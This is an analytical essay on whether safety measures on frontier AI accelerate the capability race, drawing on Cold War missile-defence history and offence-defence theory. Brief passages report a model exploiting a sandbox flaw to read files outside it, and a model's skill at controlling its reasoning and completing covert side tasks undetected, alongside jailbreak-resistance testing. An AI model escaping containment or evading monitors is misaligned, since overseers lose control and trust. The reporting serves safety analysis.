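# Do safety measures on frontier AI speed up the capability race, or only change how much is deployed?

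## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they add safety measures to prevent harm, ranging from special training to limits on network access. People disagree about how these measures affect competition between the companies. A measure that makes a powerful system safe enough to sell may encourage every company to build the next one sooner. Or it may change only how many people can use the current system, without affecting the race to build better ones. It might even slow that race. Students of war have had a similar argument since the 1960s, over whether a defence drives a rival to build better weapons or only more of them.

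### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capability in the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a release. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison quoted the company as saying that it had to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could widen access.

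On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to the restricted group. The difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The move from a handful of organisations to a public version took less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

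When a laboratory adds a safeguard to a finished model, this could change how good the best model is, how fast better ones arrive, and how many people may use the model with the safeguard.

The capability level is how good the best model is. A fixed set of tests can measure it, provided that the testers switch the safeguards off. When Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 with its classifiers blocking, the model made no progress on them. Without those classifiers, the same model has the strongest cyber capabilities in the world, according to Anthropic. A careless reader of the scores could mistake the effect of the classifiers for a collapse in capability.

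The pace is how fast that level rises, measured for example in points per year on a capability index or in months between one model and a better one. Release dates measure it poorly, because a developer can delay sales without delaying training. Anthropic, for instance, had a Mythos-class model by April and sold one to the public in June. The date a developer first has the model in-house is a better measure, but outsiders seldom learn it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, tracks a capability trajectory and how much the model speeds up the company's own AI research. Anthropic judged that speed-up to be in line with current trends, and outside testing by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, produced consistent findings. The successors came out on 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5. Neither the speed-up finding nor the twelve-week gap shows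 how the June safeguards affected the pace, because nobody knows when the successors would have come out without them.

The deployed amount covers the systems, copies, users and permissions in service. Measures of it include the number of accounts, the volume of use, the share of requests that reach the strong model, and the tools the model may operate. It can change greatly while capability stays the same. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both new models, which obliged Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It restored access on 1 July. The deployed amount was close to zero for almost three weeks, although the model was no less capable than before. Computing capacity also affects deployment. Anthropic had planned from the start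 to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on 23 June and put it back once there was enough capacity.

### Four ideas from the study of arms races

*Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) is the standard source for the distinction between better weapons and more weapons. It defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, driven by conflicting purposes or mutual fears. A state can increase its strength quantitatively, by enlarging the forces it already has, or qualitatively, by replacing them with new and more effective kinds. Germany and France ran a mainly quantitative race on land between 1871 and 1914. The French made many more young men liable for service in 1889, and the Germans added 20,000 men to their army the next year. Britain and France ran a qualitative race at sea. France launched a superior steam-driven battleship in 1850, Britain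 answered with its own two years later, and France then moved on to ironclads. In May 1861 the French had fifteen ironclads afloat or under construction and the British had seven. By 1866 Britain led again, nineteen to thirteen.

Huntington thought the key question in a quantitative race is "How much?" and in a qualitative race "How soon?" Most races have elements of both. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, because they take ever more money and men from civilian life and need public hostility to sustain them. He saw a qualitative race as more like a series of short races, each starting afresh, because each new weapon devalues the old stock and brings the rivals closer to equality. There is no good reason to apply his ranking of the dangers to AI, where much of the worry is about what a more capable system could do.

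The distinction between quality and quantity applies fairly well to AI. The level and pace of capabilities correspond to quality, and the amount deployed corresponds to quantity. But the two are not fully separate. Unlike battleships, copies of an AI model can work on developing their successors, so using more copies inside a laboratory may raise the pace, which is why Anthropic measures this effect.

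Huntington was writing about armies and fleets, and few writers on AI use his two terms. Alex Ray's short post *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* treats AI capabilities as offence and AI safety as defence, though he says he holds the comparison lightly. He does not ask whether competitors respond with better systems or with more of them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that the AI situation is clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for the party that does it. If she is right, a laboratory that hurries because its rival hurries may be misjudging its own interests, but it may hurry anyway.

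Action-reaction is the claim that one side's arms programme causes the other's. In the 1960s the dispute was over whether anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, led to MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. Such claims are hard to prove. Huntington noted that Bismarck used French agitation for a larger army in 1887 to push through an expansion of the German army, so the agitation may have been partly an excuse. A country may also react to something its rival has not done. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly exceeding its announced programme.

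In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis later sorted these dilemmas into four cases by severity. For example, a navy that guards a country's food imports could also blockade a neighbour. The neighbour cannot tell from the ships what their owner intends, so it builds some too. One side can therefore provoke a reaction even when both want only to be left alone.

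The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. On the Western Front in the First World War, trenches and machine guns made attacking extremely hard. Anthropic describes the purpose of Fable 5's classifiers in similar terms. It thinks ruling out every universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards on all kinds of requests, is probably impossible. It aims instead to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. *You Don’t Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt. 1* argues that people misread this concept, and so overclaim how easily innovation alone can give the defence the advantage.

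### The measures and their opponents

"Safety measure" is a broad term, and the kinds work at different points:

- Alignment training shapes what a model tends to do. Anthropic trains its models, after they have learned from large amounts of text, towards a written set of values that it calls a constitution.
- Safeguards are the filters, refusals and access rules that stop users from getting harmful help, such as Fable 5's classifiers.
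- Monitoring lets people see what users and models are doing and step in. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose.
- Containment limits the networks, tools and credentials that a model can reach. It can fail: Anthropic reported that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and read files beyond it. The company rated the incident as low in severity.
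- Security protects the model itself from theft and tampering.

Each of these measures guards against somebody or something. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals separately with safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend) and security controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws a similar line between helping people carry out, for instance, a biological attack and losing control of a model, so that its developer can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. A question about races must also include the rival developer or state, and a measure's effect on the race depends a good deal on which opponent one has in mind.

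Someone who wants to misuse a model can respond to a filter by looking for a new jailbreak, making more attempts, or switching to a model with weaker protection, but normally cannot build a frontier system. Huntington called forces complementary when they are of different types but meant to fight each other, like fighter aircraft and bombers. Classifiers and jailbreaks are complementary in this sense. Developers and attackers could compete over them for years without anyone training a better model as a result. This competition affects how much is deployed, since a developer can open access when the filters work and has reason to restrict it when they do not.

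A competing laboratory is closer to Huntington's opponent, because it can answer with a better model. A filter on virology questions gives it no obvious reason to do so. The distillation filter might, because Anthropic built it after finding large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities and train competing models in authoritarian countries. A competitor who loses that short cut may fall behind, which would slow the race, or may put more into its own research, which would speed it up. The filters also made it possible to release the new model, which Anthropic claimed, according to Axios, beat those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. Rivals may find a model that their own customers can buy harder to ignore than one that only a few partners are testing.

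When safety measures guard against the model itself, the developer is making the thing it guards against, so the usual picture of two sides arming does not apply. More capable models create a greater need for safety measures. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A developer who takes such findings seriously might hold back the next model until monitoring catches up, and OpenAI's framework has a section on increasing safeguards before internal use and further development. But alignment training may also make the next model more attractive to build, because a model that does what people ask is more useful.

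### Four hypotheses

The evidence has to decide between four claims about any given measure.

- It raises capability or pace. The developer or its rivals build better systems, or build them sooner, than they would have done without it. The money from a wider release could pay for the next training run, or safety research could itself turn out to improve the model, a capability spillover. Developers might also take more risks because each one now seems safer, which goes by the name of risk compensation.
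- It changes only the deployed amount. The next model is as good as it would have been and arrives when it would have arrived, but more people use the present one, or fewer do, or they use it with different permissions. Rivals who respond do so by widening or narrowing their own releases.
- It slows the race. The measure takes up staff, computing power and time, or it denies rivals a short cut, or it belongs to a policy of pacing, in which a developer goes more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up.
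- It has no effect on rivals. They carry on with the plans they already had, whatever the measure does inside the laboratory that adopts it.

The last of these is easy to overlook because anyone looking for a race tends to see reactions. Huntington cites the expansion of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s as a build-up apparently unrelated to what any other power was doing. He adds that arms races would be impossible if every state set absolute armaments goals, without regard to other states. But he distrusts declarations of such goals, since a state may make them to hide from its rivals, or from itself, that it is competing. A laboratory's claim that it ignores its competitors deserves the same caution.

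The release of Fable 5 fits the second hypothesis most easily, because one model, with a new filter, reached far more users, but it does not exclude the others. A public release at $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) can bring in money for research, the distillation filter may hold some competitors back, and other companies may have ignored the classifiers. Dates and prices alone will not distinguish these possibilities. That would take evidence that Anthropic or a competitor decided to start a training run earlier, later or on a different scale because of the safeguard.

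## Missile defence and the weapons built to beat it, 1967 to 2026

The argument over missile defence is documented in memoranda, budget dates and testimony from the officials who ordered the weapons. Evidence of this kind is scarce for AI. The argument became urgent in the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union paraded a large interceptor missile in Moscow in 1964, and by 1966 it was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around the city. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted their own system, Nike-X, but Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought that defending cities against a heavy Soviet attack would leave the country no safer.

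### McNamara's prediction

McNamara gave his reasons in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He started from "assured destruction", the ability to wreck an attacker's society after absorbing a surprise first strike. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, said the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert and estimated that 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population. He assumed that Soviet leaders wanted their own assured destruction capability against the United States. If a heavy defence of American cities took that capability away, they would build whatever they needed to restore it. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" in the speech, which the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

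He had worked through the numbers late in 1966, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. There he compared two versions of Nike-X. The lighter one would have cost $9.9 billion and given 25 cities their own short-range interceptors. The heavier one would have cost $19.4 billion and covered 50 cities. McNamara estimated American deaths, in millions, in a war in 1976 in which the Soviet Union struck first:

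| US defence | Soviets do not react to it | Soviets react to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| Lighter system | 15 | 90 |
| Heavier system | 10 | 75 |

He assumed the Soviets would respond with 200 extra mobile missiles against the lighter system and 650 against the heavier one. He concluded that the damage would not fall "in any meaningful sense". That is an odd description of the bottom row, where the heavier system still saves 25 million lives after the Soviet response.

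McNamara's figures on cost are also less one-sided than the public debate was. Opponents of ABM usually said that an attacker could cancel a defence for much less than it cost. In McNamara's table, the ratio depends on how many Americans the Soviets thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack. At 22 million, one Soviet dollar would offset four American ones. At 44 million the two sides would spend the same, and at 66 million the Soviets would spend about $1.67 for each American dollar.

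McNamara was nearly certain that the Soviets would react, but he did not say how. They could develop a new land-based missile or a new submarine missile, or add large numbers of the types they had, and any of these could carry one warhead or several. In Huntington's terms, the race might be qualitative or quantitative, and the argument against ABM was equally strong in both cases.

In the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin ABM system after all, against a possible Chinese attack. Congress had been pressing for a deployment, and President Johnson could no longer resist. Time's *The Missing Card* quoted another line from the speech, about a "mad momentum" in the development of new nuclear weapons. Such momentum can start without any action by a rival. So he was offering two explanations of the arms race, and most of the later dispute is about how much weight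 each deserves.

George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, developed the action-reaction argument in 1969, in Scientific American's *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*. He feared that the latest American and Soviet decisions would leave both countries less secure, mainly because of uncertainty. Nobody could test an ABM system against a real attack, and new missiles took years to build. A cautious planner would therefore assume that the other side's defence would work, and start responding before it existed. Rathjens thought that such reactions tended to come too early and be too large. In August of that year IEEE Spectrum (1969) printed his case against ABM next to Donald Brennan's case for it. Military supporters of deployment answered the action-reaction argument by saying that the Soviet Union could not afford the race that McNamara predicted.

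### What a defence asks of an attacker

A small example helps show where a change in quantity becomes a change in quality. Suppose an attacker has 200 missiles with one warhead each. The defender has 100 interceptors, each of which targets a different warhead and stops it with probability 0.8. On average the interceptors stop 100 × 0.8 = 80 warheads, and 120 arrive.

To get 200 warheads through again, the attacker has to send 280. It can build 80 more missiles of the same kind, or it can keep its 200 missiles and put three warheads on 40 of them, so that those 40 carry 120 warheads instead of 40. Both methods add 80 warheads and defeat the defence equally well.

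They differ in what else the attacker can do afterwards. A missile with one warhead can hit at most one silo, the hardened underground shaft that protects a missile, while a missile with three independently aimed warheads can hit three. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s, cites a calculation that a 50-kiloton warhead of good accuracy would have about a 62% chance of destroying a silo of moderate hardness. At that rate, 40 single-warhead missiles would destroy about 25 silos, and 40 missiles with three warheads each would destroy about 74. If those 74 silos are full, the attacker has destroyed more missiles than it used. The side with the silos now has to worry about a surprise attack on its missiles, though the attacker may only have wanted to get past some interceptors.

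The example also illustrates Rathjens's worry about caution. The attacker does not know that the interceptors work 80% of the time. If it plans for the worst, it assumes that they never miss and adds 100 warheads instead of 80. If they actually work only 30% of the time, they stop 30 of the 300 warheads and 270 arrive, more than the 200 that the attacker could deliver before there was a defence.

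### Did the Moscow system cause MIRV?

The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, on the Minuteman III missile, and added them to submarines the next year with the Poseidon missile. For people who believed in action-reaction, this was the best example. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes the decision to develop MIRVs as "in large part a response" to the Moscow ABM system.

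What officials wrote at the time supports that view well. McNamara listed Minuteman III, with three independently aimed warheads, and a faster Poseidon programme among the hedges he had already taken against a full-scale Soviet ABM system and Soviet MIRVs. Extra warheads also had a technical advantage over decoys, because they would remain a real threat even if radar became good enough to tell the two apart.

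The hedge was against a system much bigger than the one around Moscow. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled in a comment printed with Wohlstetter (1974), *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, that American estimates at one point had the Soviets deploying some 2,000 long-range interceptors and a further 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 they had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no identifiable short-range ABMs. In *Long Road to Reykjavik*, McNamara said it had been reasonable, though perhaps incorrect, to assume a nationwide system, because it had seemed strange to put one around only a single city.

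The evidence on the other side comes largely from the Senate. In 1968 Senator Mansfield asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, whether MIRV was the American response to the Moscow system. "Not entirely," Foster replied. Planners working on Minuteman in 1961 and 1962 had found that they had more targets than missiles. Splitting the payload let one missile cover several targets, and it then turned out to work against an ABM system too. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, was blunter the next year. He said MIRV could not be a response to the Moscow deployment because Congress had started paying for MIRV research before anyone knew of it.

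Foster and Laird had a reason to say this, because both served administrations that were seeking an American ABM system. If a Soviet defence had produced American MIRVs, senators could expect an American defence to produce something similar in the Soviet Union. But the dates in *The Origin of MIRV* mostly support them. By 1962 the Air Force was developing the warhead that Minuteman III later carried, though without independent guidance. In November 1963 the Navy got permission to define a successor to Polaris, its submarine missile, that would be better at reaching defended cities. A contractor proposed MIRVs the following summer, and that autumn the Pentagon decided to go ahead with them for both services. The instruction to the Navy also included better guidance to destroy hardened military targets, which takes more accuracy than getting past an ABM system and hitting a city.

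Bureaucratic politics also favoured MIRV. The generals wanted an ABM system and many more missiles, and McNamara was resisting both demands. MIRV helped him because it made missile defence look hopeless and covered more targets without extra launchers. The physicist Richard Garwin later said that McNamara wanted MIRVs in case the Soviets built an ABM system, while the military wanted them because more warheads destroy more targets. This account is slightly too simple, since the Joint Chiefs had at first preferred one big warhead per missile and civilian officials reportedly had to persuade them.

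Herbert York, who had run Pentagon research in an earlier administration, thought that MIRV came largely from the momentum of the technology. Engineers had already built a rocket stage called Transtage that could release several satellites, and a MIRV needs much the same thing. York concluded in 1972 that an administrative decision would probably not have stopped MIRV, because engineers would have found a way around any barrier. *The Origin of MIRV* rejects this, arguing that technology "supplies the means, not the reasons". The Soviet Union could release a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite in the early 1960s, but that ability did not lead it to MIRVs. A weaker version of York's claim is still plausible, which is that a weapon is much easier to approve once the engineering problem has been solved.

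Better evidence comes from 1972, when the ABM Treaty removed the prospect of a large Soviet defence and the United States still kept its MIRVs. That would be hard to explain if MIRV had been only an answer to ABM. Garwin recalled that officials did not really consider giving them up. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time by Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, gives other reasons for having gone ahead. MIRV was the only funded offensive programme that could answer the growth of the Soviet missile force, and the Soviets had ignored hints about a ban.

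The Moscow system probably didn't give anyone the idea of MIRV, but fear of a much larger system made the programme easier to approve and may have made it bigger and faster. Nobody knows how much bigger, because the list of targets would have created demand for MIRV anyway.

New offensive weapons also influenced decisions about missile defence. Nixon told reporters that Soviet tests of several warheads on one missile had made a pattern matching the layout of American silos, and Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that the White House saw its new ABM system, Safeguard, as the answer. Nitze thought that MIRV had also discouraged the Soviets from building defences. By his account, they designed an early interceptor to hit both aircraft and missiles, decided that it could not cope with the number of warheads on Poseidon, and kept only the anti-aircraft role. If he was right, the Soviets gave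 up this missile defence partly because of the weapons they expected the United States to field against it.

### Chevaline

Britain's answer to the same Moscow system is easier to interpret. Its Polaris submarines carried sixteen missiles each, and each missile had three warheads that fell around a single target. Britain could count on having only one submarine at sea at all times, with 48 warheads, and wanted it to be able to destroy Moscow. The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors around the city, enough to fire two at each warhead. If each interceptor had a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, as in the example above, each warhead would get through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and about two of the 48 would arrive.

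The United States could swamp a defence with warheads, but Britain had too few. It decided against buying Poseidon with its MIRVs and in the 1970s modified Polaris instead, under a secret programme called Chevaline. Engineers hardened the warheads against the radiation from nuclear-armed interceptors. They also took one of the three warheads off each missile to make room for decoys and a device that released them in space. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a submarine's 16 missiles now released two warheads and eight decoys, and that Soviet radar could not tell them apart. The defenders would see 160 objects and could destroy 80, so on average 16 of the 32 warheads would get through. That is eight times as many as would get through from the unmodified missiles, even though the submarine would launch fewer warheads.

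This was a change in quality while the quantity went down. The cause is clearer than with MIRV, because decoys do not cover more targets and would have been useless against an undefended city. Institutional motives played some part, since the work helped keep Britain's nuclear weapon designers employed. Chevaline cost about £1 billion, and Parliament did not hear of the project until 1980. It reached the fleet in 1982, ten years after the treaty limited the defence it was meant to beat. The limit may even have made Chevaline worth building, because decoys that could confuse 100 interceptors might not have been enough against several thousand.

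### The treaty and the growth in warheads

The ABM Treaty provides a reverse test of McNamara's argument. If defences drive offensive build-ups, a ban on defences should slow them. In May 1972 the two governments agreed not to defend their territory as a whole and to limit themselves to two small sites each, a limit they cut to one in 1974. The United States had closed its only site by the end of 1975.

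Offensive forces went on growing. Matthew Costlow's *The Missile Defense "Arms Race" Myth* (2021) gives about 1,500 Soviet warheads on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1972 and almost 6,000 in 1982. On submarine missiles the number rose from 500 to about 1,500. Costlow works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours missile defence, and he took these figures from a 1983 Pentagon booklet, published when the Reagan administration was asking Congress to fund its own build-up. A rough check supports the 1982 ICBM figure. A table published that year by Robert Berman and John Baker of the Brookings Institution lists 150 Soviet missiles of one new type, with four warheads each, and about 300 of another, with six each. The Soviet Union also had 308 of the heavy SS-18, most of them with eight or ten warheads. These three types alone carried roughly 5,000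 warheads, not counting those on older missiles.

Costlow sums up the Cold War pattern by paraphrasing Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." But there are other explanations for the same decade. The treaty did not limit MIRVs, and a companion agreement froze the number of launchers, so the easiest way to expand was to put more warheads on each missile. Berman and Baker also date the design of the new Soviet missiles to the 1960s and the first flight tests to 1972 and 1973, so the treaty came too late to stop them. The Soviets may well have been responding to American MIRVs, which would be action and reaction with no missile defence involved.

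Supporters of the treaty add that the growth would have been worse if each side had also needed to overwhelm a national defence, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The figures count against the popular version of the theory, in which restraint in defence brings restraint in offence. They are weaker evidence against McNamara's own claim that a heavy defence would be enough to provoke a build-up, because he never said that nothing else could.

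### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at the RAND Corporation, thought there had been no arms race to explain. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he complained that people used the term without saying what they were counting: money, launchers, weapons, explosive power or changes in performance. In the second of his two articles, he counted several of these for the United States. Spending on strategic forces, corrected for inflation, had fallen from more than $19 billion in its peak years to $6.77 billion in 1974. Total explosive power had once been two and a half times its 1972 level. The number of offensive warheads had grown by roughly half since the end of the 1950s, but their average yield had fallen by more than three quarters. Soviet spending rose steadily over the period. Wohlstetter called the two countries rivals, but thought "race"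 was a stretch for parties moving in different directions.

He also attacked the idea that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet plans and then built too much. He checked 51 predictions of Soviet offensive deployments that two Defense Secretaries had given to Congress. The Soviets deployed more than the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases, and more than the top of it in 42. A large estimate also did not have to produce a large reaction, since the size of the Soviet missile force was one of McNamara's reasons for not building a thick ABM system.

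Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, whose reply appeared with Wohlstetter's second article, said that Wohlstetter had picked the one category where the forecasts were too low. They argued that the government had overestimated Soviet ABMs, Soviet MIRVs and Chinese missiles, and had used those estimates to justify American MIRVs and ABMs. A writer in The New York Review of Books went further, claiming that the experts usually overestimated the danger. Halperin and Stone have the stronger case on defences. The forecasts that mattered for MIRV were those of Soviet ABMs, and they were far too high. Most of Wohlstetter's counts also stop in 1972, when the Americans had been deploying MIRVs for only two years.

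Wohlstetter conceded that the American shift from bombs to air-launched missiles, ICBMs and submarine missiles was at first basically a response to Soviet air defences. He thought this qualitative reaction had helped the United States manage with less explosive power, and he agreed with Huntington that a government can use better weapons as a substitute for more of them. If so, his falling totals cannot show that nobody was reacting.

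### Russia and China after 2002

The same difficulty affects the figures for Russia. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 so that it could build a defence against small attacks by states such as North Korea. By 2021 it had 44 interceptors for this purpose and planned to have 64 by 2030. National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021) disputes the belief that others would hold back if the United States did not build such things. Costlow's counts of Russian long-range missiles, on land and at sea, are the main evidence:

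| Year | Missiles | Warheads | Warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,104 | 5,116 | 4.6 |
| 2005 | 777 | 2,942 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | about 490 | 1,666 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | about the same | 1,856 | about 3.8 |

Costlow does not name his source for these figures, but they agree closely with independent analysts' estimates in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Russia's declarations under New START, the 2010 arms treaty, are also flat, at 1,537 warheads in early 2011 and 1,549 in September 2022. The counting rules differ a little, but on either count Russia did not respond to the American withdrawal by racing to increase its number of warheads.

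Russia had little need to. Even if all 44 interceptors worked, which was unlikely, they would stop only 44 of its 1,856 warheads. Russia was also retiring old Soviet missiles that it could not afford to replace, and it had accepted treaty limits. Costlow replies that it would not have accepted those limits if it had felt insecure. That is a fair point, but we can learn little from Russia's case about how states react when a defence threatens them, because Russia already had forty times as many warheads as its rival had interceptors.

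A reaction is easier to see in the kind of missiles Russia kept. START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. But START II had never come into force and already had many opponents in Moscow, so the American withdrawal may have been more a convenient occasion for abandoning it than the cause.

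In March 2018 President Putin presented a set of new weapons and said that the American withdrawal had forced Russia to develop them. Costlow goes through them one at a time:

- Sarmat, a very heavy ICBM, replaces an older missile that the Soviet Union first deployed in 1975 and went on fielding when the United States had no missile defence.
- Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft, looks more useful in a regional war than against the American homeland.
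- Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at high speed, can evade interceptors, but it also flies low enough to shorten the warning time, which Russia would value anyway.
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo (no relation of the American missile), and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, have the best claim to be direct responses, since they go under or around a missile defence.

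Costlow still doubts that the last two prove much, because Russia can already overwhelm 44 interceptors. He quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the former deputy secretary general of NATO, who thinks such weapons are mainly for show. She may be right, but a state that builds a weapon for show because of a rival's defence is still reacting to that defence. Avangard's longer history fits neither side's argument well. Soviet engineers began work on its forerunner in the 1980s, when they were looking for an answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a much larger shield. If the initiative prompted that work, they were reacting to a defence that the United States never built.

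China is the harder case for the critics. By Costlow's count, it had about 20 ICBMs in 2000, 40 in 2010 and 98 in 2020, plus 48 missiles on submarines. The 44 American interceptors could stop very little of the Russian force, but on paper they could have stopped most of a Chinese force of 20 single-warhead missiles. China therefore had a reason to expand that Russia lacked. Costlow points out that China had other reasons, such as American conventional forces in the Pacific, and that US intelligence was predicting the growth two years before the decision to leave the treaty. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Congress had made a national missile defence official policy in 1999, and China could have been reacting to that.

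Costlow's article appeared in spring 2021, and he allowed that the next twenty years might be different. That summer, researchers found new silo fields on satellite pictures of the Chinese desert, and the Pentagon later counted at least 300 silos in three fields. Its annual reports put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 in 2024. By the arithmetic above, China would need only 35 extra warheads to offset 44 interceptors with a success rate of 0.8. The American defence of 2021 can therefore explain only a small part of an increase of around 400, unless Chinese planners were preparing for a much larger defence in the future. Silos full of missiles also make a first strike against China harder, which would be useful to China even if the United States had no interceptors.

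### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a larger system, a shield for the whole country that would include interceptors in space. It was soon renamed Golden Dome. The order covered attacks by "peer" rivals as well as rogue states, dropping the limit Costlow had relied on when he argued that Russia and China had no good reason to respond. In May Trump put the price at $175 billion and said the system would be working by the end of his term.

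China and Russia had already issued a joint statement that month calling Golden Dome deeply destabilising. China then urged the United States to abandon it. Speaking for Russia alone, a Kremlin spokesman was milder, saying that the matter was for the Americans to decide and that the two countries should resume nuclear arms talks. In October 2025 Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon. He had unveiled both weapons in 2018, so Golden Dome cannot have led to their development, though it may help keep them funded.

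Missile counts up to late 2026 come too early to show the effect of Golden Dome. MIRV took about six years from the decisions of 1964 to the first deployment, and Chevaline took longer. China was already expanding its arsenal before the announcement, so more silos or warheads in the next few years would not prove a reaction. New START expired in February 2026, removing the legal ceiling on Russian and American warheads, so if Russian numbers rise, it will be hard to separate the effect of the shield from that of the treaty's end. Budget papers or design changes that refer to space-based interceptors would be better evidence, but governments seldom publish those quickly.

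### Quality, quantity and cause

A state's response seems to have depended a good deal on the size of its force compared with the defence. Russia had so many warheads after 2002 that it could let the total fall. Britain could not overwhelm the defence with numbers, so it changed the missile. China started with a small force and had room to expand it. MIRV fits neither side of Huntington's distinction, because the same decision gave the United States both more warheads and a new ability.

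New weapons seldom originated as a response to missile defence, though Chevaline is the main exception. MIRV already had backers who wanted to cover more targets, and heavy Soviet missiles had their own designers and uses. These people cited enemy defences, often ones that existed only in forecasts, as another reason to fund the weapons, which were kept after that reason no longer applied. Staff at an AI laboratory could similarly use a rival's safeguard to argue for a project they already wanted. Evidence of this would be a waiting project that got money or computing power sooner because of what the rival had done.

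## Offence-defence theory and its transfer to AI, 1978 to 2026

Missile defences provoked strong reactions in some countries and weak ones in others. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave a general account of when one country's defences alarm others, which writers on AI have since borrowed. His two variables were whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

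### Jervis's two variables

Jervis split the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is how many dollars a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces that exist today, it is better to strike first or to wait. He thought the first question mattered most for arms races, and the second for whether a crisis ends in war.

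Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence. One state adds forces worth $100 million. Its neighbour regains its old level of security by spending $50 million, and the first state answers with $25 million. The additions keep shrinking, and total added spending levels off at about $133 million for the first state and $67 million for the neighbour. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, the replies are $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and they keep growing. Jervis argued the shrinking case without figures, concluding that when defence is cheaper, states that are content with what they have can probably avoid an arms race.

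Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon that outsiders could distinguish from an offensive one was the missile submarine. Its missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were no use for hunting other submarines, so one side could add more submarines without endangering the other side's. A missile in a silo could destroy a city in retaliation or another silo in a surprise attack, so neither side could ignore how many the other had. Jervis listed city defences among the mainly offensive measures, although most people would call them defensive. A government whose population is safe from retaliation is freer to change the status quo by force.

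The two variables give four cases:

- Offence has the advantage and the weapons look alike. This is the most dangerous case. A state that only wants to keep what it has buys the same weapons as an aggressor, and attacking may be its best protection. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close, though he admitted that his theory did not easily explain how the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.
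- Defence has the advantage and the weapons look alike. New arms still worry the neighbours, but they add more to their owner's security than they take from anyone else's, so states can react slowly. Jervis thought this fitted most of history, when fortifications were strong but the armies behind them could also attack.
- Offence has the advantage and the weapons look different. Peaceful states can buy defensive weapons, and they get a warning when somebody starts buying the other kind. Aggression may still be easy, and a nervous state may strike first.
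- Defence has the advantage and the weapons look different. Jervis called this "doubly stable". He thought Europe would have been in this position in the early 1900s if its leaders had understood what trenches and machine guns could do.

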